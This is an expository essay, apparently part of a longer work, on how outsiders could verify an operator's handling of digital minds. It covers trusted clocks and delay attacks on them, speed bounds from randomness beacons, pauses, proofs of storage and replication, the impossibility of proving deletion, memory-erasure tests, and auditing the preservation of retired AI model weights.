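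Each enclave also has to learn how many ticks make a second. It asks the time server to wait for a set period before replying, and counts the ticks until the reply arrives. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) attacked this step in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. The original software is closed, so they wrote their own version, in which the server answers some requests at once and others after a second, and the enclave calculates the tick rate from the difference.

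Encryption hides the contents of these messages, but an attacker can tell the two kinds apart by how long they take. Bettinger and colleagues delayed the slower replies by 100 milliseconds, so the enclave counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second and its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. When they delayed the immediate replies instead, the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second.

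The fast clock on one compromised machine then pushed the clocks of two honest machines forward, and they could have passed the error on to others. In Triad, an enclave that has lost track of time adopts another enclave's time if it is later than its own. This stops clocks from going backwards, but it also makes them all follow the fastest one. If every clock gained 113 milliseconds per second, a mind running at 100 times real speed would appear to run at about 90 times real speed.

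*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the system to prevent this. Enclaves still compare their clocks, but never adopt each other's time. They measure the length of a second over a much longer period, for example 100 seconds, so a short delay causes less error. Each enclave also repeats the comparison about every 1.5 seconds, even if nothing has interrupted it, and gives out the time only if its clock agrees with the outside server and with enough of the other enclaves.

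| Measurement | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| Error on several machines, no attack | Tens of milliseconds to seconds | Within 1 millisecond |
| Largest undetected slowing of a clock in the attack tests | About 10% | About 0.007% |
| Effect of that attack on the clock | Loses 93 milliseconds every second | Stays within 0.13 milliseconds |

Without an attack, TriHaRd's clocks ran at the right speed to within 0.3 parts per million, or about ten seconds a year. The attack in the table also limited the compromised machine to giving out the time for only 60% of the test. Clocks that ran too fast always became unable to give out the time.

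A verifier of digital minds needs far less accuracy than this. A clock that was wrong by 10% could still distinguish a mind running at ten times real speed from one running at a hundred times. A bigger problem is that TriHaRd assumes that attackers control fewer than half the machines. One operator would own all of the nearly 7,000 servers that run the example emulation, so other organisations would have to run most of the clocks. Both systems also assume that the attacker wants to keep the clocks available, but an operator who wants to pause a mind may not care about that. The attack tests ran three enclaves on a single machine, so they did not include a hostile network between data centres.

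Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that a time protocol cannot completely prevent delay attacks unless its messages take the shortest path, which today's internet does not guarantee.

Fernandez and colleagues use a scale of trusted clocks from Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023). At the first level, the clock is guaranteed only never to go backwards. The second level is a trustworthy remote clock whose messages an attacker can delay. At the third, which Fernandez and colleagues claim Triad reaches, an attacker can delay the time only by interrupting the program. At the fourth, an attacker can neither interrupt the program nor delay the time. No clock can reach the fourth level if the attacker can cut its power, but the second level is enough for a verifier who only wants to know the average speed over minutes or hours.

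### Bounds that need no local clock

The verifier can use the order of events instead of the operator's clock. A state must already exist when its hash enters the public log. If the state depends on an unpredictable number, it cannot have existed before somebody published that number. Services called randomness beacons publish such numbers at regular intervals. NIST, the American standards agency, set up one that issues a new value every minute.

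Suppose a digital mind passes through state a and later state b, with D seconds of simulated time between them. The hash of a was in the log by time t1, and b depends on a random value issued at t2. The operator must have reached a by t1 and cannot have reached b before t2, so at least t2 − t1 seconds passed between them. The average speed is therefore limited:

r ≤ D / (t2 − t1)

Reversing the roles gives a lower bound. If a depends on a value issued at t0, and the hash of b was in the log by t3, at most t3 − t0 seconds passed between them:

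r ≥ D / (t3 − t0)

For example, state a depends on a value issued at noon, and its hash is in the log five seconds later. State b, ten simulated hours after a, depends on a value issued at one o'clock, and its hash is also in the log five seconds later. Between 3,595 and 3,605 real seconds therefore passed between the two states. Ten simulated hours is 36,000 seconds, so the average speed was between 9.99 and 10.01 times real speed.

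Delays can loosen these bounds but can't make them false. The upper bound rises if the operator submits the hash of a late, which makes t1 later, or feeds the mind an old random value at b, which makes t2 earlier. The lower bound falls in the same way. In Triad, by contrast, a delayed message led to a clock that was wrong but seemed right.

The random value must affect the mind, or at least the protected program must ensure that it goes in at the right moment. If the value only appeared beside the state's hash in the log, the operator could have computed both states in a burst earlier and attached the values later. An emulation that models random noise at its synapses could use each public value to reseed that noise. Every later step would then depend on the value, so the operator could not compute those steps in advance.

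The bounds also depend on the honesty of the organisations that supply the values and times. If a beacon secretly gave the operator tomorrow's values today, the operator could run tomorrow's simulation early. Hashing together values from several beacons would protect against this as long as at least one of them did not leak its values early. The witnesses could also supply the values and times. If each added the time and a fresh random number to its signature, every receipt would contain a value the operator could not have predicted, and the program could use that value in the next stretch.

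The verifier still has to know D, because a hash does not reveal how many steps led to it. Without trusted hardware, the operator could understate the number of steps, and the verifier would have to rerun samples or ask for a zero-knowledge proof. The bounds apply only to the logged timeline, not to unlogged copies.

### Bursts between checkpoints

An average can hide large changes in speed. The mind in the example lived through ten hours in one hour of clock time, an average of ten times real speed. But the operator could have run it at 100 times real speed for six minutes and then paused it for 54. The states and the random values would look the same either way.

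If experience depends only on the computation, as Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suppose, the mind has lived through ten hours either way. The burst still matters to people outside, because a mind could think for ten hours before anyone had time to answer it. A machine that can run one mind at 100 times real speed could also use the 54 idle minutes to run nine unlogged copies, each of which would live through ten hours.

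More frequent checkpoints leave less time between them for bursts of speed. The table below assumes that the mind averages ten times real-time speed, the machine can reach 100 times, and each hash enters the log within five seconds of its random value.

| Time between checkpoints | Bounds on average speed between them | Longest possible hidden pause | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9.99 to 10.01 | 54 minutes 5 seconds | 24 |
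| 1 minute | 9.2 to 10.9 | 59 seconds | 1,440 |
| 10 seconds | 6.7 to 20 | 14 seconds | 8,640 |

Shorter intervals give looser bounds on the speed within each one, because the five-second uncertainty is a larger share of the interval. The verifier can still get the precise hourly average by comparing two entries an hour apart. The main drawbacks are the extra entries and the time the mind spends waiting for receipts.

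The program can also request receipts after a fixed amount of simulated time. If it has to stop for one every 100 simulated seconds, it needs 360 receipts for ten hours of the mind's life. An operator who ran those ten hours at 100 times real speed and then paused the mind for the rest of the hour would need a receipt every second for six minutes and then none for 54 minutes, and the witnesses would see the pattern. To hide it, the operator would have to spread the running across the hour, perhaps by running each 100-second stretch in one second and then pausing for nine.

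The witnesses could also enforce a speed limit. If they waited at least ten seconds between receipts, a mind that needed a receipt every 100 simulated seconds could not average more than ten times real speed, however powerful its hardware. This would prevent the operator from exceeding the agreed speed and paying a fine afterwards. But the witnesses would then control how fast a person thinks, so the mind and the operator should both have a say in the limit.

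Trusted hardware could also measure the burst directly. Keyfort, a set of tools for protected programs in cars and small devices, can report the time of day and how long a program has actually been running. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for features that drivers pay for by the hour, whose use a dishonest driver would want to under-report. For a digital mind, subtracting the running time from the clock time would give the length of the pauses, and dividing simulated time by running time would give the speed between them. In the example, six minutes of running time would give a speed of 100.

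Keyfort's clock needs only about 50 lines of trusted code, but Wilde and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot compromise the hardware or the software that monitors it. If that assumption failed, a false local clock would still have to agree with the outside witnesses over the whole hour, so the operator could only move time from one part of the hour to another.

### Pauses

No security chip can make an operator keep a mind running. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe a hypervisor that can pause, resume, copy and move a protected virtual machine at any time. They write that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch", and say this is a deliberate limit of the design that AMD does not intend to remove.

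A mind cannot notice a pause by itself, but it could learn of one afterwards from the log. The operator can't reuse an old receipt, so if witnesses include the time in their receipts, the first one after the mind wakes gives the true date. The program could then set the mind's calendar from that receipt instead of from a date the operator supplies. The mind would still have the wrong date until the receipt arrived.

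Outsiders also can't know how long a pause lasts until it ends. Suppose a mind that normally reports every ten simulated seconds writes an entry at noon and the next at three o'clock. At one o'clock, the verifier knows only that an entry is late. At three, it can calculate that the mind averaged less than a thousandth of real speed since noon. The two entries would be the same whether the operator had stopped the mind for three hours or run it extremely slowly, and the mind couldn't tell the difference either.

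When an operator plans a pause, the program can first record the reason, who asked for the pause and the date when the mind should resume. A power cut leaves no such entry, so a missing entry doesn't prove bad intent. But frequent unexplained gaps, or gaps that affect only certain minds, would be grounds for asking the operator to explain them.

A mind may itself ask to be paused. In the virtual home Christiano imagines, a person may even choose a permanent pause. He also suggests that the home could pause itself when the operator does not supply the computing resources it has requested. The log should distinguish these cases, because restarting someone who chose never to wake would violate that choice, while a mind that stopped for lack of resources might want to resume as soon as possible.

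### When the entries stop

If an operator pauses a mind and never resumes it, the log looks the same as if the operator had deleted it, because the entries stop in both cases. The verifier can estimate which is more likely, but cannot determine which happened by waiting.

Suppose an operator pauses nine minds without an entry for every one it deletes without an entry, and half of the remaining pauses end each month. After six months, 9 pauses remain for every 64 deletions, so a mind that is still silent has an 88% chance of having been deleted. If one of every nine pauses is permanent, that chance is only 47% after six months and stays below 50% however long the verifier waits, because permanent pauses are as common as deletions.

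Other evidence can separate the two:

- If the mind resumes with the next step count and the right parent entry, it was only paused. If it resumes from an earlier step, the operator has rolled it back and may have erased the later state.
- The verifier can send the operator a challenge that only someone who holds the stored state can answer in time. A correct answer shows that the mind still exists.
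- If every mind that uses the same witnesses goes silent at the same moment, a network failure is more likely than a series of deletions.
- An inspector might find the storage drives switched off with their seals unbroken, which suggests a pause, or find them shredded, which suggests a deletion. Shredded drives do not rule out a copy somewhere else.

The operator can produce most of this evidence more easily than the verifier can, so an agreement should require the operator to explain gaps between entries. For example, it could allow 72 hours without an entry, after which the operator would have to answer a challenge or be in breach. An operator who still had the mind could answer the challenge with little effort.

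A penalty doesn't bring the mind back. Asad and colleagues note that customers who need a service to stay available rely on spare machines, several cloud companies and contracts. A digital mind could similarly keep an encrypted backup with a second operator, who would start it if the first operator stayed silent too long. But if the first operator had only paused the mind, resuming the original would then create a fork.

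The witnesses could prevent the fork by accepting the backup as the mind's only continuation and refusing receipts to the original. If the backup was a week old, the person would then lose a week of memories, and the version that had those memories might never run again. Christiano's trusted device makes recovery harder because it never signs two different inputs for the same step. A backup could therefore catch up only if someone had kept every signed input since it was made, and the first operator probably holds both those inputs and the device. If the deadline is too short, a power cut could make someone lose a week of memories, but if it is too long, a hostile operator could keep them paused for years before anyone was allowed to start the backup.

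## Why existence is easier to prove than deletion

An operator can prove that it still has a silent mind's data by answering questions about that data. The method comes from cloud storage, where customers worry that a company has lost or deleted files that nobody opens.

### Questions about a stored mind

The simplest test uses a hash with a secret key. Before handing over a file, the customer chooses several keys, hashes the file with each, and keeps the keys and the results. Later the customer reveals one key and asks for the matching hash, which the company can compute only if it has the file. Juels and Kaliski (2007) point out in *PORs* that every check uses up a stored hash and makes the company read the whole file. For the example emulation, each check would take about 28 hours.

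Sampling costs far less. Suppose the protected program divides the state into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them, so that the state hash in the log is the root of this tree. The verifier can then check the state as follows:

1. It picks k blocks at random and asks for them.
2. The operator returns the blocks with their inclusion proofs.
3. The verifier checks each proof against the root in the log.

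If a fraction f of the blocks is missing, each question has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a block that the operator still has. The chance that at least one of the k questions lands on a missing block is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the file is missing, 300 questions have a 1 − 0.99^300 chance, or about 95%, of detecting the loss. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that 460 questions raise this above 99%. The formula does not include the file's size, so 300 questions work as well for 10 petabytes as for 10 gigabytes. For the emulation, the answers and their proofs would total less than 2 megabytes.

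Those 2 megabytes are still pieces of somebody's mind, and *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), by the same researchers, introduced a method that avoids sending them. The customer attaches a short tag to each block in advance. The company then combines the requested blocks and their tags into a single answer of slightly more than a kilobit, which the verifier can check without receiving any of the blocks.

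Sampling is poor at finding small losses:

| Share of the state missing | Amount missing from 10 petabytes | Questions for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 terabytes | 300 |
| 0.01% | 1 terabyte | 30,000 |
| One part in a million | 10 gigabytes | 3 million |

At 10 to 100 bytes per synapse, 10 gigabytes covers between 100 million and a billion synapses. That may be enough to hold the memory of a crime, and an operator might want to delete the blocks that hold it.

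Error-correcting codes protect against small losses that spot checks would miss by adding redundant blocks. If the code can rebuild the state from any 99% of the blocks, an operator who loses less than 1% can still recover everything, and 300 random checks will probably catch one who loses more. But codes that span a whole large file are too slow, so engineers usually encode small groups of blocks separately. An operator who knew the groups could make one unrecoverable by deleting a few blocks, so Juels and Kaliski encrypt and shuffle the blocks to hide the groups. They also mix in "sentinels", random check blocks that look like all the others, which the verifier asks the operator to return.

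In the worked example, a 2-gigabyte file grows by about 15%. If the company then corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, the customer has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being unable to recover the file. One challenge of 1,000 sentinels has at least a 71% chance of detecting the damage, and the chance that twelve such challenges all miss it is less than one in a million.

The operator could not be trusted to encode the mind, because an operator who knew which blocks were sentinels could keep those and delete the rest. The logging program inside a protected chip could encode it instead. The scheme also assumes that the file never changes, since an update shows the operator which blocks are ordinary data. A running mind changes at every step, so the verifier would have to ask about a saved copy, such as the one behind the latest full-state hash in the log.

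Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, require that it be possible to extract the data from any prover that passes such a scheme's test. The reasoning is that a machine which reliably answers random questions would also answer questions about every block in turn. But the operator can still switch the machine off when someone tries to extract the data this way. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that a company can pass the test and then refuse to release the file. A kidnapper who holds a stored mind for ransom would also pass.

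### Stored or running

A stored copy of a mind can pass all these tests without being run. To find out whether an instance is running, the verifier has to ask for the state that follows an input nobody could have predicted, since a stored copy does not contain that state. The public random values that reseed the mind's synaptic noise could also serve as this input, if the operator logged the hashes of the next few states. A conversation would be weaker evidence, because the operator could have another program imitate the mind.

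The verifier still has to check that the new states are correct. *Hawkeye* (2026) considers an auditor who repeats a GPU's computation on an ordinary processor. This is difficult because different chips round numbers differently, as does the same chip under a heavier load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, although it always produced its most probable token.

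Their solution for language models is for the provider and the verifier to share the random seed. The verifier runs the model over the provider's own output, so a difference at one token does not affect the next. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. From 300 tokens, the method can distinguish almost perfectly between a model and a version with its numbers reduced to four bits.

The same approach could be used to check an emulation one step at a time. A neuron's next state depends only on its own data and the signals that reach it. If the emulation has 86 billion neurons, each takes up about 116 kilobytes of the state. The operator could log the hashes of two neighbouring states, and the verifier could then choose 300 neurons at random, obtain their data and signals, and recompute that single step. If the operator had computed 1% of the neurons wrongly, the verifier would have a 95%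 chance of noticing. Nobody has tried this on an emulation. It would avoid most of the moral problem with rerunning a mind, since few people would count running 300 neurons for a thousandth of a second as running the person again.

Checking that a program's steps were run correctly does not show which mind was running. Karvonen and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that record "fingerprints" of a model's internal activity. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and obtain perfect fingerprints, even though the model never produced the text. Similarly, an operator could run the approved program from an invented state and pass every check on its steps. The verifier therefore needs a chain of logged states that leads back to the mind in question.

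### One copy that answers for two

Suppose an operator promises to keep backups of a mind in two cities. Both sites could answer a verifier's questions correctly even if the second had deleted its copy and was forwarding its questions to the first. *Proofs of Replicated Storage Without Timing Assumptions* describes the same problem for a customer whose storage companies secretly share one copy of a file.

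Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017), in *Proof of Replication*, propose a way to check that each copy takes up its own storage. Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues, in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, explain a basic version, in which every copy is encoded differently:

1. The operator combines each block with a hash of the copy's own identifier and the block's position.
2. It puts the result through an encoding that is slow to compute but quick to reverse. Extra processors cannot speed up the encoding of a block.
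3. It stores the encoded blocks.
4. When the verifier asks for random blocks, the operator has to return them before a deadline that is shorter than the encoding time.

An operator who kept only the first copy could decode it quickly but could not re-encode it as the second copy before the deadline.

This method relies on slow encoding, so large files take a long time to prepare. Fisch and colleagues estimate that preparing a 1-gigabyte file this way would take more than 13 days on a machine with few processors. The example emulation is ten million times larger, so the same machine would need more than 350,000 years. Each block's encoding can be much faster if it depends on earlier blocks, because then only the whole sequence has to be slow. With a simple chain, though, an operator could store every tenth block and quickly recompute the nine in between. To prevent this, Fisch and colleagues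 link the blocks in a more complicated pattern, so that any large set of missing blocks contains a long sequence that the operator must recompute in order. Ateniese, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Scalability in Decentralized Storage*, report that most such schemes still need more resources as the number of stored files grows.

Even a perfect proof of replication would not show that the mind is safe from accidents. The operator could encrypt both copies with one key and store that key in one place. The operator would pass every challenge, but damage to the key would make both copies unreadable. Both copies could also be on the same drive, where one failure could destroy them. Fisch (2018), in *PoReps*, concludes that these proofs "fundamentally cannot guarantee" redundant storage. The proofs show that the operator has set aside enough space for two copies and can recover the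 data.

Timing can help show that the copies are in different places. If verifiers near two cities several hundred kilometres apart each receive an answer within a millisecond of asking, one copy cannot have answered both.

A verifier can tell two running instances apart more easily by giving them different random inputs. Their states then diverge, so the operator has to compute both. One machine might alternate between them, but it would still be running two instances. If both received the same inputs, one computation could produce the responses for both.

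### The hidden drive

Now suppose that two operators have each agreed to delete a mind. Operator A erases all its copies. Operator B first copies the state to a drive, disconnects the drive and locks it in a cupboard. From then on, B does exactly what A does. The verifier can read the logs, demand signed reports, watch both operators overwrite their disks and ask any questions it likes. It sees the same thing in both cases, so for any test it might devise,

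probability that A passes = probability that B passes

A test that passes 99% of operators like A also passes 99% of operators like B. A stricter test will fail honest operators just as often as dishonest ones. Random questions, longer tests and faster computers do not change this. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) concludes that a server holding ordinary data cannot prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying leaves no trace.

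Passing the test should not change the verifier's opinion either. If it believed beforehand that one operator in ten would keep a copy, it should still believe that one in ten of the operators who pass has kept one. It may have other good reasons to trust a particular operator.

Proofs of existence work because an operator that has lost the state can't answer questions that require it. Deletion is harder to prove because an operator that secretly keeps a copy still has everything an honest operator has, so it can give any answer the honest one can.

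Researchers have met a similar problem in "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of somebody's data from a trained AI model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) explains that inspecting the model cannot show whether a company removed a record, because training with or without it can produce identical parameters. The paper instead requires the company to prove that it ran an agreed procedure and that the record is absent from the new training set. The proofs also have to cover every later update, or the company could put the record back. The company could still add the same data under a different identifier, a problem the paper leaves open.

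A proof about one model also provides no evidence about a second one. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) warns that a dishonest company could keep several versions of a model behind a service whose workings customers cannot see. Likewise, a digital person who asked an operator to remove a painful memory could receive proof that the new state came from an approved edit, even though the operator still had the old state.

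### Whether the argument applies to an emulation

The argument has three premises: the operator could at some point read the state in a usable form, the operator had unmonitored storage, and the data is classical, meaning that people can copy it without disturbing it.

The first premise probably holds for a mind made by scanning a brain. Engineers build a working model from microscope images, and unless protected hardware carries out that whole process on encrypted data, the operator has a readable copy of the initial state, S(0), before any protection begins. An engineer who designed a mind from scratch could more easily create it inside a protected chip, where the operator would never see it unencrypted. The operator could still copy the encrypted data, but the copy would be useless without the key. Some limited proofs of deletion depend on encrypted copies being useless in this way.

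The premise can hold for early states and fail for later ones. Suppose an operator secretly keeps S(0), moves the mind into protected chips and erases it there thirty years later. The operator may be unable to recover those thirty years, but it can still restart the person as they were on the day of the scan. If it also recorded every input, it could recompute the later states from S(0). The chips could prevent this recomputation by mixing in random numbers that never leave them.

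The second premise, unwatched storage, is hard to rule out. A cupboard of disk drives could hide the example emulation. Even over a secret connection of one gigabit per second, copying it would take only two and a half years, which is short compared with a human life. To rule out a copy, the verifier would have to watch every drive and cable from the moment the state first became readable, because a copy could already be hidden elsewhere by the day of the deletion.

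Some proposals for proving deletion leave this problem out. In *IoT Expunge* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), a cloud company proves that it has deleted old sensor records, such as a university's Wi-Fi logs. The scheme assumes that the data exist on a single storage device, and Panwar and colleagues call tracking down other copies a significant separate problem. Their assumption may suit a company defending itself against unfounded lawsuits, but it excludes operator B.

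The third premise holds for any mind that runs on ordinary computers, because its state consists of ordinary bits. Quantum data would be an exception. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf describe a protocol that uses quantum data to detect large-scale copying, but someone who reads only a few bits has a good chance of going undetected.

A biological brain might depend on quantum details that nobody can copy. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, treats it as an open scientific question whether quantum mechanics puts interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting human brains. If it does, an emulation might not match the original person closely enough to count as a copy of them. But an operator could still copy an emulation running on ordinary chips as easily as any other file.

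### At least n and at most n

Because an operator can hide a drive, it cannot prove that it is keeping to any limit on the number of copies, including the limit of zero that deletion requires. An operator with eleven copies can hide one and behave exactly like an operator with ten. The operator with ten can show that it has at least ten, subject to the limits of proofs of replication, but it cannot show that it has at most ten.

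An upper limit on a mind's experience is hard to prove for the same reason as deletion. An operator can prove that a mind has lived through at least a thousand hours, but not that it has lived through no more than that, because a fork on other hardware might have lived through a million. To prove the minimum, the operator shows the mind's saved states and lets the verifier check a sample of the steps between them.

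If a contract permits exactly two instances, the witnessed log can show that two exist, but it can stop a third only if that instance's program needs receipts to run.

Rules that set a minimum are much easier to enforce than rules that set a maximum. A verifier can check that an operator keeps a backup of each mind, runs it for at least eight hours a day or gives it at least a certain amount of computing power. It has no equivalent check for rules against secret forks, illegal copies or more than a million voters from one template. Many of the worst things an operator could do to a digital mind, such as torturing a secret copy, would break rules that set a maximum.

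Legislators could rewrite some of these rules as minimums. For example, a rule that forbids operators to kill a mind could become a duty to keep it retrievable and answer a challenge every month. Legislators can't rewrite a ban on copying this way.

### The duty to produce a mind

A writ of habeas corpus requires whoever is holding a prisoner to bring that person before a judge. A court could give the operator of a digital mind a similar order. If somebody accused the operator of killing the mind, the verifier would take the last state hash from the log and ask the operator for random blocks of that state. Correct answers would show that the state still exists.

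The operator would not have to start the mind, which matters if the person asked for a permanent pause or if waking them would create a fork. The court would not have to read the mind either. Juels and Kaliski suggest a similar use in lawsuits, where one side's lawyers could check, without seeing their contents, that the other side had archived a list of documents.

The deadline has to allow time to fetch disks from storage, but a long deadline could also let the operator recompute a state it had deleted. Suppose the operator deleted the current state of a ten-year-old emulation but kept S(0) and all the inputs. At 100 times real speed, it could recompute the state in about 37 days. With a deadline of two months, it could pass the test by putting the mind through its whole life again. A deadline of 72 hours would prevent this at that speed.

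If the operator fails the challenge, the court knows only that the operator did not produce the mind. A fire may have destroyed it, or somebody may have lost the key. The operator may also be hiding the mind because it prefers the penalty for destroying it. But an innocent operator that still has the mind can clear itself quickly and cheaply, so putting the burden of proof on the operator is reasonable.

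An operator that obeys a court order to destroy illegal copies has nothing to show that a disobedient operator could not also show. Treating the lack of proof as guilt would convict every operator that obeyed, and accepting a sworn statement would acquit anyone willing to lie, so the court would need other evidence, such as testimony from staff or records of 330 disk drives that nobody can account for.

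A claim of deletion can still be disproved later. If a copy surfaces after ten years, its holder can prove that the mind survived by answering a challenge against the old state hash. The possibility of a whistleblower might therefore deter an operator from keeping a copy, even one that no test could have found. A court would still have to decide whether the operator had kept the copy or a thief had taken it before the deletion.

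The duty to preserve some minds also conflicts with the duty to delete others. An operator that expects to be accused of killing minds has a reason to keep spare copies of all of them, including those it has promised to delete. Courts would strengthen this incentive if they punished operators much more severely for missing minds than for hidden copies. If a person wanted to die and asked the operator to erase every copy, keeping a spare would betray them, and they would have no way of knowing about it.

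### Promises to keep retired AI models

At least one AI company has already made a promise that proofs of storage could support. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, a possibility it described as speculative. The announcement did not give outsiders a way to check that the weights are still stored.

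Such a check would be much easier for a retired model than for an emulation, because the model's weights never change and so suit Juels and Kaliski's original scheme. For a 2-terabyte model, the company could publish the root of a Merkle tree over the encoded weights, and an auditor could ask for 300 random blocks every month. The answers would total about a megabyte, and a version of the scheme with tags would keep even those blocks private.

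The company would need to publish the root while the model was still in service. Otherwise it could preserve a different model from the one it retired, or publish the root of a file of random numbers. Before the model was retired, an auditor with access to the weights could rerun a sample of its outputs, as Karvonen and colleagues do, and confirm that the published root belonged to the model customers were using. Each monthly answer would prove only that the weights existed that month, and a company that went bankrupt could stop answering. An encrypted copy held by a second organisation would protect the weights better than repeated proofs from the company.

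Keeping a model's weights does not preserve its individual conversations. In the terms used for digital minds, the weights are closer to the program C, and each conversation adds its own state. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the final state of each instance, or enough data to rederive it, which goes further than a promise to keep the weights. The text of a conversation and its random seed take up little space, but users may have asked the company to delete them. The company could prove to the model's defenders that it had kept the conversations, but could not prove to users that it had deleted them.

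## Methods that give limited proof of deletion

An operator cannot prove that no copy of a mind exists anywhere, because it could be hiding a drive that holds one. It can sometimes prove something narrower, for example that one machine no longer holds the mind, or that nobody can decrypt the remaining copies. The value of such a proof depends mostly on where the mind's data had been before deletion.

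### Filling a machine with random data

A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory. Researchers developed the idea for cheap networked devices such as sensors, which may contain malicious software that pretends to delete itself. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a simple version:

1. The verifier generates as much random data as the device has memory.
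2. The device stores this data over everything it held before.
3. The verifier asks for blocks at random positions.
4. The verifier accepts the proof if every block is correct.

Nobody can compress random data, so a machine with 10 petabytes of memory that holds 10 petabytes of it has no room left for a mind. If the operator keeps old data in a fraction f of the memory, the same fraction of the random blocks is missing. As with proofs of storage, k questions then detect the fraud with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k:

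- If the operator keeps 10% of the memory, 100 questions catch it with probability 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%.
- If it keeps 0.1%, 3,000 questions catch it with probability 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95.03%.

The example emulation almost fills its machine's memory, so an operator could keep the whole state there only by compressing it. Even if the operator compressed it to a tenth of its size, the verifier would almost certainly detect it with 100 questions. Smaller programs are harder to detect. A 2-terabyte AI model takes up only 0.02% of the same memory, so the verifier would need about 15,000 questions for a 95% chance of detecting it.

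An operator might try something cleverer than leaving out whole blocks, such as storing a shortened description of all of them. Bursuc and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any such strategy. If the memory has m blocks of w bits, and the operator keeps y bits of old data (where y is at least m + w), its chance of passing k questions is at most

(1 − (y − m − w)/(mw))^k + m(m + 1)/2^w

With 4-kilobyte blocks, the formula guarantees a detection rate of about 94.5% in the second case above, almost the same as the simple estimate. Short blocks weaken the guarantee. With 32-bit blocks, the last term exceeds 1 for any memory larger than about 260 kilobytes, so the formula no longer guarantees any detection.

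The verifier has to know how much memory the machine really has. The program that stores the data and answers the questions also takes up a little memory, which it can't overwrite.

### Help from another computer

The first protocol of this kind, by Perito and Tsudik, required the device to return a checksum of all the random data. A dishonest device could forward the data to a second computer, have it work out the checksum, and leave its own memory untouched. Designers therefore assumed that the device was isolated during the test. To isolate it, the verifier would have to jam its radio signals or put it in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them. In a data centre, someone would also have to unplug the network cables.

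Bursuc and colleagues replace isolation with the weaker assumption that any helper is too far away to answer in time. The verifier asks for one block at a time and measures how long each answer takes. The proof holds even if the helper has unlimited storage and computing power and, between questions, can communicate freely with the device and rewrite its memory. Rewriting the memory does not improve the operator's chances over choosing the best contents once and leaving them there, because each question is random and independent of earlier ones.

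Sending enough random data to fill the emulation's memory would take about 28 hours, the same time as copying the mind. In another version, the verifier sends only a short random seed, and the device computes the blocks itself by hashing each block's number together with some earlier blocks. A device that discarded blocks could recompute them, so Bursuc and colleagues link the blocks in a pattern that makes this too slow, much as proofs of replication do. They prove that their protocol erases all but a small part of the memory, while the proof for one earlier protocol covered only 1/32 of the memory.

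Passing the test shows only that a machine was clean at the time. An operator could copy a mind to a hidden drive, pass the test and then load the mind again. Bursuc and colleagues point out that the test also does not replace the tools that protect deleted data from forensic laboratories. It shows that the device stored random data, but a laboratory might still find physical traces of what was there before.

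### Wiping an AI data centre

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 draft, proposes a similar test for AI servers. It estimates that filling the volatile memory (which loses its contents without power) in a pod of perhaps a few hundred AI chips would take tens of minutes, and that filling the servers' solid-state drives would take hours.

A server can read its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server's memory takes one to two microseconds, even over a fast data-centre network. The draft estimates that the network card adds tens to a few hundred nanoseconds of random variation if engineers tune the software well, so the difference should be detectable. Distance makes it easier to detect, since every 100 metres of fibre adds a microsecond to the round trip. Blocks of 4 kilobytes are small enough for such a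 test, since a 400-gigabit-per-second link can send one in about 80 nanoseconds.

All of this is still an estimate. The draft reports no demonstration, on any network, that a timing test can tell one server's memory from another's. It calls for measurements of how quickly different kinds of memory respond from different points in a network, and for teams that try to cheat the test. It describes the engineering firm Amodo Design's experiments with memory wiping as early work. Physically disconnecting the servers from one another would avoid the timing problem, but someone would have to disconnect every machine under test.

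The order of the work also matters. If the verifier wiped one pod after another, the operator could move a hidden mind from untested pods to pods that had already passed. If the verifier released the memory before it had finished with the drives, the mind could move from the drives to the memory. So the verifier would have to keep all the memory and drives full until it had tested the last drive, which would mean stopping every program in the building for hours.

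That would pause any other minds in the data centre, and the operator would need to store their states in the meantime. Those states could serve as part of the filling. The operator can't compress them if they are encrypted with keys it doesn't have. Their hashes are already in the log, and the verifier could ask for random blocks of them just as it asks for random blocks of noise.

### Spare capacity in flash drives

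Solid-state drives use flash memory, which cannot write new data directly over old data. It writes in pages of a few kilobytes but erases only in much larger blocks, and every erasure wears it out a little. When a computer overwrites a file, the drive's controller usually puts the new version on an empty page and marks the old page as invalid. The old data stays there until the controller erases the block.

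Drives also contain more flash than they report, so that the controller has empty pages to work with. *Ghosts of Deletions Past* (Diesburg, 2016) cites a 2011 study that found 6% to 25% additional, unreported space. A program that tries to fill the drive with random data fills only the reported part. Asking more questions doesn't help, because none of them can reach the unreported space.

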